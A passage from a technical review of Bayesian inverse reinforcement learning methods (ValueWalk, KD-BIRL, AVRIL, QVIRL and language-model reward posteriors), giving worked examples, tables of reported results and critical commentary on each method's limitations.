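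The results in *RewardUQ* confirm that the quality of those features matters. The Bayesian head and an ensemble of small heads did much better on language models that had already been trained as reward models. On general-purpose models, they did worse than methods that also adjust the deeper layers. The Bayesian head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of three training datasets. The study didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-behaved language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses such estimates to choose which comparisons to request, with a posterior over a head of about 512 parameters.

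Some methods extend the posterior beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a pre-trained model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes both the features and the final weights random, but the randomness in its features represents ambiguity in people's preferences rather than uncertainty about whether the network has learned the right features.

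*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses networks with over 4,000 weights between the two hidden layers alone, and lets every layer vary, but only along 200 directions. These directions are the main ones in which the weights moved during a short training run. A Kalman filter maintains a normal distribution over positions along them and updates it after each comparison.

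On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 computer-generated comparisons each, this method predicted new preferences at least as well as last-layer MCMC, ensembles and two other methods. It was more than 40 times faster than last-layer MCMC, mainly because it processes each comparison once without revisiting earlier ones. But the wider posterior made little difference for imitation, since policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well. For images, Zhou and Biyik returned to pre-trained embeddings, because each filter update becomes too slow when the input has many dimensions. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

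## Sampling Q-values instead of rewards: ValueWalk (2024)

Bayesian REX is fast because its likelihood contains no Q-values, but it needs rankings. With demonstrations alone, a sampler still has to connect each reward to the Q-values it implies. ValueWalk, the MCMC method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this without a forward solve by sampling Q-values and computing the reward that each set implies. Two earlier methods sampled rewards and tried to save computation elsewhere.

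### Sampling near the demonstrations

How and Michini (2012) wrote in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* that the original algorithm, PolicyWalk, was too inefficient for "even moderate problem sizes". PolicyWalk randomly picks which state's reward to change, although the demonstrations may cover only a small part of a large state space and provide little information about the rest. How and Michini instead focus the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. In his thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) describes the method as a cooling schedule and a kernel that scores each state's relevance. In simulations, the method converged substantially faster than PolicyWalk and found equally good solutions.

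The relevance kernel reduces the number of proposals, but the forward solves still involve the whole MDP. A cooling schedule normally makes a chain less and less likely to accept moves that lower the probability, so later samples gather near the peak instead of following the posterior. Michini's comparison of the two algorithms used policy loss, which would not reveal this.

Michini's later method learned manoeuvres for a real quadrotor helicopter and a remote-controlled car by inferring subgoals, which are much simpler than general reward functions. It divided a demonstration into parts and explained each part by a subgoal, a state the demonstrator was trying to reach.

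### Solving some rewards in advance

In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) do the forward solves before sampling. They choose a set of training rewards, find the optimal policy for each by policy iteration, and record how those policies behave. To estimate the likelihood of a new reward, they average the recorded behaviour, giving more weight to training rewards close to the new one.

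Suppose the reward has one unknown parameter, which is 0 in one training reward and 1 in the other. One state-action pair makes up 10 per cent of the records for the first reward and 70 per cent for the second. A proposed reward of 0.5 is equally close to both, so the pair's estimated share is 40 per cent. The estimate moves towards 70 per cent as the proposal approaches 1. The sampler can propose any number of rewards without another forward solve.

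Covering the space of rewards is difficult. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to rewards equivalent to the true one, but the proof requires unlimited data and training rewards that cover the whole space. They also use a Gaussian kernel with Euclidean distance, so with k training rewards, the weights in the average depend on at most k − 1 combinations of the reward parameters, and the likelihood is flat in every other direction.

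The revised version of *KD-BIRL* included a test on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards and three training rewards, so the data could inform at most two combinations of the 25. The posterior mean still led an agent to the correct corner, but it was wrong in other states. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns. They used two weights on a 10 × 10 grid and three in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where a neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. The sepsis test had four training rewards, which could inform at most three combinations, just enough for the three weights. In that test, the method generally lost less value than the approximate Bayesian method AVRIL when there were fewer than 1,000 recorded choices.

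The early version also argued that likelihoods based on Q-values can produce irrational updates, in which weaker evidence for a set of rewards makes that set more probable. Its counterexample miscalculates e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) as 0.387. The correct value is about 0.269, which is below the 0.378 it is compared with, so the update is rational. The revised version drops this argument.

### From Q-values to a reward

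ValueWalk keeps the Boltzmann likelihood and reverses the direction of the calculation. For a finite MDP with known transitions, each step works as follows.

1. Propose a vector Q with a value for every state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state according to Q, and build a matrix P̄ that gives the probability of moving from each state-action pair to the next one under those choices.
3. Compute the reward as R = (I − γP̄)Q, which is the inverse Bellman equation in matrix form.
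4. Evaluate the prior at R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP̄.
5. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood directly from Q.
6. Multiply the two results, and accept or reject Q and R together.

The third step is a single matrix multiplication, which replaces PolicyWalk's forward solve. If the reward depends only on the state, the chain samples state values instead of Q-values, because most tables of Q-values do not correspond to any such reward.

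The determinant corrects for the stretching of the space when rewards are converted to Q-values. Suppose a demonstrator can stay in a room or leave it, which ends the episode. Each action has its own reward with a standard normal prior, and γ = 0.9. If staying is best, its Q-value is ten times its reward, so a range of rewards becomes a range of Q-values ten times as wide. The determinant is therefore 0.1 where staying is best and 1 where leaving is best. Before any demonstrations, the probability that staying is best is one half. Without the determinant, the stretched region would get ten times too much weight, and the sampled probability would be 91 per cent.

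Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. This may be because their demonstrations left little doubt about the best actions. The determinant cancels in the acceptance ratio as long as the best actions stay the same. The sampler can also store it until they change, which saves time because computing a determinant takes about as much work as evaluating a policy exactly.

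Bajgar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the accepted rewards follow the reward posterior in the long run. Their implementation softens the choice of best action to make the result differentiable. This makes the determinant formula an approximation, because the policy shifts slightly with every change in Q.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This algorithm treats the current sample as a ball on a landscape defined by the negative log posterior, where probable values lie in valleys. It gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the landscape to follow its motion in small steps, and proposes the point where it ends up as the next sample. If the simulated motion were exact, the ball's total energy would stay constant and the algorithm would accept every proposal.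 The small steps introduce errors, so the algorithm accepts a proposal with probability exp(−ΔH) if the total energy rises by ΔH, and always accepts if it falls.

In the ten-trial example from the first section, the slope of the log posterior is 8 − 10σ(d) − d. With a push of 1 and a step size of 0.3, the ball moves from the peak at d = 0.90 to d = 1.51 in three steps, a distance of just over one posterior standard deviation. The energy rises by about 0.035, so the sampler accepts the move with about 97 per cent probability. A random walk with steps of 0.1 needed about 32 steps to drift that far.

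With only one unknown, a simple jump to 1.51 would also work fairly well, since the chain would accept it 59 per cent of the time. The gradient is more useful when there are many unknowns, because it gives a direction for moving all of them at once. Bajgar and colleagues use a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which sets the length of each path automatically by stopping when the path starts to turn back.

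### Separating the two gains

Bajgar and colleagues timed three samplers on gridworlds: the original PolicyWalk, their version of it with Hamiltonian proposals, and ValueWalk. The table gives each sampler's seconds per effective sample and the ratios between neighbouring methods.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | ValueWalk | Gain from gradients | Further gain from sampling values |
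|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1 times | 4.0 times |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 2.2 times | 5.9 times |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 | 13.4 times | 23.9 times |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Using gradients accounts for a factor of about 13, and sampling values instead of rewards accounts for the remaining factor of 24. Gradients made almost no difference on the smallest grid. A random walk has only nine rewards to explore there, while each Hamiltonian proposal needs several forward solves.

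The last column mostly measures the benefit of avoiding forward solves. It may also reflect a change in how correlated successive samples are, because the posterior has a different shape over values than over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues didn't test a random walk through values, so the table cannot show how much gradients help once forward solves are removed.

ValueWalk took only 8 per cent longer per effective sample at 144 states than at 36, but the time must eventually rise faster because the matrices grow with the number of states. The largest grid was also smaller than the ones Choi and Kim used in 2011.

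ValueWalk was faster without noticeably changing the posterior. On the 3 × 3 grid, the rewards from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in any of the nine states. The demonstrator walked around a penalty of −30 to reach a final state worth 10. Most rewards were concentrated near their true values, but the final state's reward was sometimes slightly negative. The demonstrator might have gone there to escape worse penalties elsewhere, and the samples with a negative final reward also had negative rewards in other states.

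### Continuous states

When there are too many states to list, ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a neural network and samples the network's weights. It computes rewards only at a chosen set of states and actions, using the inverse Bellman equation, which averages over possible next states. A model of the environment can supply those next states. Without one, the sampler uses the single next state in the recorded data, which is exact only if transitions are deterministic.

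The prior is a Gaussian process, under which nearby points are likely to have similar rewards. Bajgar and colleagues set by hand how quickly this similarity decreases with distance. The likelihood still uses the Boltzmann formula, now with the network's Q-values.

This version loses some of the guarantees of the finite one. It has no determinant correction, and in general none can be computed, because the number of network weights need not equal the number of rewards and so the matrix need not be square. Without the correction, even an infinitely long chain may not follow the posterior for the stated prior exactly. If the sampler has only the demonstrations, it never evaluates rewards in places the demonstrator avoided, so it cannot infer why the demonstrator avoided them.

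Bajgar and colleagues call ValueWalk the first MCMC-based algorithm for Bayesian IRL in continuous spaces. Michini's thesis had already inferred subgoals from continuous driving data with a Bayesian mixture model, so the claim is safer if limited to general rewards. Continuous actions are harder because the likelihood needs an integral over them, which ValueWalk approximates with a sample of actions. Bajgar and colleagues say this can work when actions have few dimensions, but leave more complex cases, such as robots with many joints, to future work.

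### Hours against minutes

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with AVRIL on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Each method learned from 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations, without access to the environment. The researchers ran each test with five sets of demonstrations and scored each resulting agent on 300 episodes. ValueWalk's agent took the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples, so it didn't need reinforcement learning afterwards either.

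With 15 demonstrations, both methods performed close to the expert's level, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. Its advantage was therefore on small datasets, where a posterior should be most useful.

They also tested how well each method predicted the expert's actions in 100 other demonstrations. ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more confident with more data. AVRIL's predictions improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where its initial average log-probability was about −10. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the expert's action, compared with 0.25 from guessing uniformly among the four available actions. AVRIL also tended to become less confident with more data, which suggests it had overfitted the small datasets.

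Bajgar and colleagues think ValueWalk did better because it samples the Q-values, while AVRIL keeps only a point estimate of them. This is plausible, but AVRIL also restricts the reward posterior to a normal distribution, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train and AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, so every ValueWalk run was at least 24 times as long as any AVRIL run. Training took this long even though the networks were small. CartPole used a single layer of 8 units (about 60 weights) and Lunar Lander used two layers of 24 (about 900 weights), assuming each network takes the state as input and returns one value per action. ValueWalk avoids forward solves, but it still needs thousands of samples. Each sample can take many gradient steps, and every step uses all the demonstrations. Once trained, the agent needs less than a millisecond per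 decision.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest that slow but more exact samplers are also useful for checking faster methods. On the 3 × 3 grid, ValueWalk's samples showed that some of AVRIL's reward distributions were far too narrow, making the true rewards of the penalty and the goal extremely improbable.

### Dividing the work among processors

Running a sampler on several processors can also shorten the wait. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tested this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. Their demonstrations come from several experts with different rewards, and the sampler infers how many types of expert there are. Gibbs sampling updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. Their sampler alternates between assigning each demonstration to a type and updating each type's reward weights with a random-walk step.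 Every new set of weights requires a forward solve.

Katupilla and Lakshminath split the demonstrations among the processors. Each processor runs one round of both updates on its own share, and the program merges the results. They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with 16 features, using 20 demonstrations of 20 steps each, ten demonstrations from each of two types of expert. The clustering score in the table is 1 if the demonstrations are grouped perfectly by type and about 0 if they are grouped at random.

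| Processors | Seconds for 100 rounds | Speed-up | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 times | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 times | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 times | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 times | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 times | 0.035 |

The peak speed-up of 4.79 times came with a nearly useless division into types. Part of the speed-up came from moving from one processor to two, a gain that Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute to the time the program needs to compile its code. Moving from two processors to eight made the program only another 1.7 times faster.

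They trace the loss of accuracy to the merging step. Two processors that start with the same reward weights soon have slightly different versions, and the program counts each version as a separate type. With 16 processors, it found 16 to 18 types among 20 demonstrations. They propose assigning demonstrations in parallel but updating each type's weights in one place, which should fix this.

They also argue that the rewards themselves stayed accurate, because the error in the weights hardly changed with the number of processors. But that error, measured between vectors scaled to length 1, was always between 1.15 and 1.37. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so the recovered weights were far from the true ones even on a single processor.

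## Fitting an approximate posterior by optimisation: AVRIL (2021) and QVIRL (2026)

ValueWalk took hours even on small control tasks because it needs thousands of samples. Variational inference avoids sampling from the posterior by searching a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distributions, for the member closest to it. Inference becomes a gradient search, as in maximum-likelihood IRL, but the result is still a distribution over rewards.

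### Turning the integral into a search

Let q(r) be the approximating distribution. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the KL divergence,

KL(q ‖ p(r | D)) = E_q[ln q(r) − ln p(r | D)],

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The posterior contains the evidence p(D), which nobody can compute for a large problem. Substituting Bayes' theorem and rearranging gives

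ln p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(r | D)), where ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D | r)] − KL(q ‖ p(r)).

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the first term on the right must lower the second. The first term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), doesn't contain p(D). It is higher when rewards drawn from q explain the demonstrations well, and lower the further q is from the prior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same derivation but replaces the log-likelihood with a penalty based on stochastic dominance, a way of ranking whole distributions.

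In the ten-trial example from the first section, take q to be a normal distribution over d with mean m and standard deviation s. Setting the slopes of the ELBO to zero gives

m = E_q[8 − 10σ(d)] and 1/s² = 1 + 10 E_q[σ(d)(1 − σ(d))],

with the solution m ≈ 0.94 and s ≈ 0.58. To find it by gradient ascent, an algorithm draws a standard normal number ε, sets d = m + sε, and adjusts m and s to raise the objective at that d. As in guided cost learning, the noise in the gradients averages out, and each step can use a small batch of the recorded choices.

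The family of distributions being fitted limits how accurate the approximation can be. A common choice gives every unknown its own independent normal distribution. If two unknowns have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation less than half the true value.

Variational inference would also need a forward solve for each sampled reward, and the gradient would have to pass through every step of that solve. Chan and van der Schaar consider this extremely impractical.

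### AVRIL's two networks

Chan and van der Schaar's method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together. A reward encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over its reward. A Q-network returns one Q-value per action. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training raises the sum of three terms:

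ln P(a | s) − KL(q(r | s, a) ‖ p(r)) + λ ln q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term is the Boltzmann log-probability of the demonstrator's action, computed from the Q-network. Training on this term alone would be behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's choices. The second term keeps the reward distribution close to a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The third connects the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under the encoder. For example, if the Q-values of two successive actions are 2 and 1.5, and γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. If the encoder's standard deviation is 0.3, a predicted mean of 0.5 gives a small penalty and a mean of −1 gives a large one.

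This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, and λ sets its strength. AVRIL never solves for the Q-values of a given reward. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that it trains faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need.

The AVRIL paper acknowledges that using a single Q-function with a distribution over rewards is "theoretically suspect", because each Q-function is defined for one reward function. It aims instead for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

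### Control tasks and intensive care

AVRIL learns offline, using only recorded demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander with 1 to 15 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step of each (every fifth in Lunar Lander). AVRIL matched the demonstrator's performance on all three tasks, though not always as quickly as methods designed only for offline imitation.

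Offline learning suits medicine, where nobody can let an algorithm experiment on patients. Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, with one decision per patient per day. In one task, each method predicted whether doctors put the patient on a ventilator. In the other, it also predicted whether they gave antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision on both tasks, but the differences were small. On the ventilator task, every method had a 90 to 92 per cent chance of scoring a random ventilated patient above a random unventilated one.

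The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below normal, which makes medical sense. In a simpler linear version, blood pressure had the largest effect on the estimated value of a patient's state. Chan and van der Schaar also trained a new policy on the learned reward alone, and it matched the doctors' choices almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. But hospital records contain no true reward to compare with, and predicting actions well doesn't show whether the reward distribution has the right width. Chan and van der Schaar did examine the width in a toy gridworld, where the standard deviation was highest in states the demonstrator rarely visited.

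### Why one Q-function makes the posterior too narrow

Bajgar and colleagues object that AVRIL's reward posterior depends on a single estimate of the Q-function, and therefore on a single policy. Many Q-functions can explain the same choices. For example, adding 10 to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged but changes the rewards that the Bellman equation implies. A full posterior has to include all these possibilities, but AVRIL's Q-network represents only one, and the third term pulls the reward distribution towards the rewards that one implies.

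AVRIL's objective also makes the posterior's width depend on λ, regardless of the evidence. Suppose the Q-network implies a reward of zero for some state and action, and the prior is a standard normal. The sum of the second and third terms is then highest when the reward distribution has variance 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1 the posterior is almost the same as the prior, at λ = 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.71, and from λ = 1 upwards it collapses to a point. If the same step appears ten times in the data, the objective counts both terms ten times, so the best width stays the same.

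Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity when they ran AVRIL, modified to use known transition probabilities, on a 3 × 3 gridworld with a prior standard deviation of 66 for each reward. At λ = 0.2, the posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where ValueWalk's samples showed that it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and at λ = 0.1 the posterior roughly matched the prior. The AVRIL paper doesn't explain how to choose λ.

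### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues address this with Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), released in August 2026 and listed in the 2026 volume of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL derives rewards from Q-values, but it fits a normal distribution over the Q-values instead of sampling them.

For each state and action, a neural network returns a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, and an embedding, which is a short vector. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated. Together these outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of state-action pairs.

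The correlations matter because a reward is nearly a difference between two Q-values. For a deterministic transition, the variance of the reward is

σ_R² = σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ² σ_V²,

where V′ is the value of the next state. Suppose Q and V′ both have a standard deviation of 5 and γ = 0.9. If they are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of 6.7. If their correlation is 0.98, it is only 1.1. QVIRL can therefore be very uncertain about how good a whole region is and still fairly certain about each step within it.

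The value V′ is the largest of the next state's Q-values, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two normal variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, it uses the exact mean of the maximum,

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), where ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω.

Here ω is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats the maximum as normally distributed, combines it with the third action's value in the same way, and repeats this for any remaining actions.

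The maximum of two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. A simpler alternative uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here gives a mean of 0 and, with γ = 0.9, overestimates the preceding reward by about 0.5. Bajgar and colleagues found that this alternative usually works well too, because one action is often clearly best, and they recommend starting with it when reimplementing the method.

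### The approximate likelihood and the loss

QVIRL also needs the probability of a recorded action when the Q-values are uncertain. No exact formula exists for the average of the Boltzmann probabilities over a joint normal distribution, so Bajgar and colleagues use the approximation

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′, including a itself, and v is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. With two actions, β = 1 and a mean difference of 2, the better action has a probability of 88 per cent if the Q-values are certain. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, this falls to 79 per cent. The approximation was reasonably close to a simulation with 10,000 samples. When the researchers tried random samples during training instead, the training became unstable.

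The loss is

−Σ ln P(a | s) + KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)),

where q(R) is the normal distribution over rewards that the Q-values imply. Every part has a formula, so training is ordinary gradient descent with no forward solve and no sampling of rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues call this loss similar to the ELBO, but the difference could matter. The ELBO averages the log-probability of the data over q, while QVIRL averages the probability of each choice over q and then takes the logarithm. This treats the demonstrator as drawing new Q-values before each choice, so repeated choices provide much less evidence about one fixed set of values. In the ten-trial example, QVIRL's loss gives a standard deviation of 0.91 instead of 0.58. With 80 choices of A in 100 trials, it gives 0.81 instead of the correct value of about 0.24. The posterior would stay wide no matter how much data there was. The effect is probably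 smaller when demonstrations rarely repeat a noisy choice, as in the gridworld tests below.

In continuous spaces, the KL term compares the reward distribution with the prior only at a batch of states and actions. The batch can include transitions from the learner's own policy, so that QVIRL also learns about states the demonstrator avoided. The user must then also choose a weight for the KL term. Bajgar and colleagues report that QVIRL is robust to this weight, whereas AVRIL is sensitive to λ.

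### Posterior quality on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 gridworlds of 8 × 8 cells with random rewards. In each one, a simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gave five demonstrations of at most five steps. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference posterior and compared both variational methods with it. They chose AVRIL's λ to give the smallest distance to the reference on ten separate gridworlds, which gave AVRIL an advantage.

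The distance in the first row of the table is how far probability has to move, on average and in units of reward, to turn one distribution into the other. The last row measures how much the predicted action probabilities differ from ValueWalk's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the sampled posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
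| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Difference in predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL clearly approximates the posterior better than AVRIL does. However, the intervals are a weaker test than they appear, because 25 choices provide little information about 64 rewards. The prior was the distribution that generated the rewards, with a standard deviation of 3. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned this prior would also cover the true reward 90 per cent of the time, and its log density would be about −2.52. The distance to the sampled posterior is better evidence that QVIRL learned something from the demonstrations. QVIRL's predicted actions were only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's.

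### Cautious policies

A posterior lets an agent avoid actions that would be terrible under some plausible reward. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the learner knows the reward of every cell except one. The agent can reach the goal quickly through the unknown cell or take a detour. Under the posterior mean, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the shortcut. If the agent values each reward at its mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's Q-value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

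For each method, they derived two policies on the 100 gridworlds, one from the mean reward and one that maximised the average return over the worst 10 per cent of sampled rewards. In the table, a score of 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the best possible return, both under the true reward. The last two columns show how every policy performs on ValueWalk's samples.

| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Average over its worst 10% |
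|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's mean policy performed nearly as well as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's did worse than acting at random. But QVIRL's cautious policy gained only 0.7 points in the worst cases, well within the margin of error, and lost 16.8 points on average. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Even exact samples gave a gain of only 2.2 points, so there was little to gain from caution on these tasks.

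The policy that is optimal for the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst 10 per cent of cases. Maximising the true reward doesn't require avoiding states that the demonstrations never covered, but the learner can't rule out bad rewards there.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Active learning uses the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next. Bajgar and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the demonstrator's starting state. One picks the state whose demonstration should provide the most information about the reward, and the other targets the risk that the learned policy performs much worse than the best one.

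On the gridworlds, the learner could request five-step demonstrations up to 30 times. With the information rule, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. The rule needs a distribution over Q-values, which AVRIL lacks, so the researchers sampled rewards from AVRIL's posterior and ran value iteration on each. That would take too much computation in a larger environment.

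On Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one demonstration and then requested ten-step segments, choosing among 100 starting states. Both rules did substantially better than picking states at random. The experiment didn't include a rule based on a simpler measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble, so it's unclear how much of the benefit requires a Bayesian posterior.

### Atari from pixels

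With fixed demonstrations, QVIRL reached the expert's level on Lunar Lander and on a simulated motorway with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. The other methods had caught up by the time they had 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on the motorway.

Bajgar and colleagues then trained QVIRL on Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels. Each observation was a stack of four 84 × 84 greyscale frames. A convolutional network learned image features together with the rest of the model, whereas Bayesian REX keeps its features frozen. Each method received 20 demonstrations. The table gives the game score and the average log-probability of the expert's actions in five other demonstrations.

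| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-probability | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's scores were within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's, which returns a point estimate, so estimating a distribution reduced performance little, if at all, here. Training on one GPU took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

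Pong scores are weak evidence about reward inference, because behavioural cloning came within a point of the best method without inferring any reward. The log-probabilities are more informative. QVIRL's are much higher than the other methods', partly because only QVIRL's probabilities account for uncertainty in the Q-values. But guessing evenly among the six actions in each game would score −1.79, and QVIRL did worse than that on both games, so it was still overconfident.

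We don't know whether QVIRL's posterior is accurate on Atari, because no sampler can provide a reference posterior at that scale. The evaluation also doesn't include training a new policy on the recovered Atari rewards or testing those rewards in a modified game. Clark's method and the likelihood are both computed over a finite list of actions, so applying QVIRL to a robot with continuous controls would require replacing both.

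QVIRL's developers ran all the tests, and all the demonstrators were simulated. On the gridworlds, Lunar Lander and the motorway, QVIRL was also given the exact rationality coefficient that had generated the data. In a separate gridworld test with incorrect coefficients, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

### Rewards for language models

The same ideas have been applied to language models in two quite different ways. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL to text. Its model adds two output layers to a language model. One gives the Q-value of each possible next token, and the other gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward after each token. The reward models had only 117 or 140 million parameters. Training finds a single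 value for each parameter, so the distribution is over the reward of each piece of text, not over the network's weights.

One version learns from demonstrations and the other from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The second version picked the better response more often than a standard Bradley-Terry reward model in all six tests, by between 0.25 and 7.3 percentage points. Its advantage was slight when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. On harmlessness, for example, the resulting model won 9.2 per cent of comparisons with the model fine-tuned on Bradley-Terry rewards, lost 9.1 per cent and tied the rest.

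The demonstration version had the highest accuracy in two of the six tests, apparently without seeing any rejected responses. But in five of the six tests, its scores match those of another variant that did use rejected responses to two decimal places, so this result needs checking. Fine-tuning used only the mean reward, and none of the experiments tested whether the standard deviations were accurate. The method also uses a single Q-function, as AVRIL does.

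Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a distribution over reward weights to find out what a language model has been trained to do. They fine-tuned models with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward by comparing each model's responses with those of the original. The likelihood is again Bradley-Terry, with the fine-tuned model's response as the preferred one, so it needs no Q-values. The reward is linear in features from the language model, whose billions of parameters are frozen and have no distribution. Each feature has one weight, giving 2,048 weights for Llama 3.2 1B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, and each weight has an independent normal distribution.

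The inferred reward was higher for the fine-tuned model's response in 75 per cent of pairs for the smaller Llama model and 77 per cent for the larger. Bou and colleagues processed the data in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. When they trained the original model on the mean reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on the mean rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, which is good evidence that the mean became more useful with more data.

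Bou and colleagues also treat the shrinking posterior as evidence that the reward is becoming better identified, and they expect conflicting data to widen it. With this likelihood and independent normal distributions, the best width for weight i satisfies

1/σᵢ² = 1/σ₀ᵢ² + α² Σ E[p(1 − p)] Δᵢ²,

where σ₀ᵢ is the previous width, α is a fixed scale, p is the predicted probability of each preference, and Δᵢ is the difference between the two responses in feature i. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so a correctly fitted posterior can never widen. It would shrink even if someone had assigned the preferences at random.

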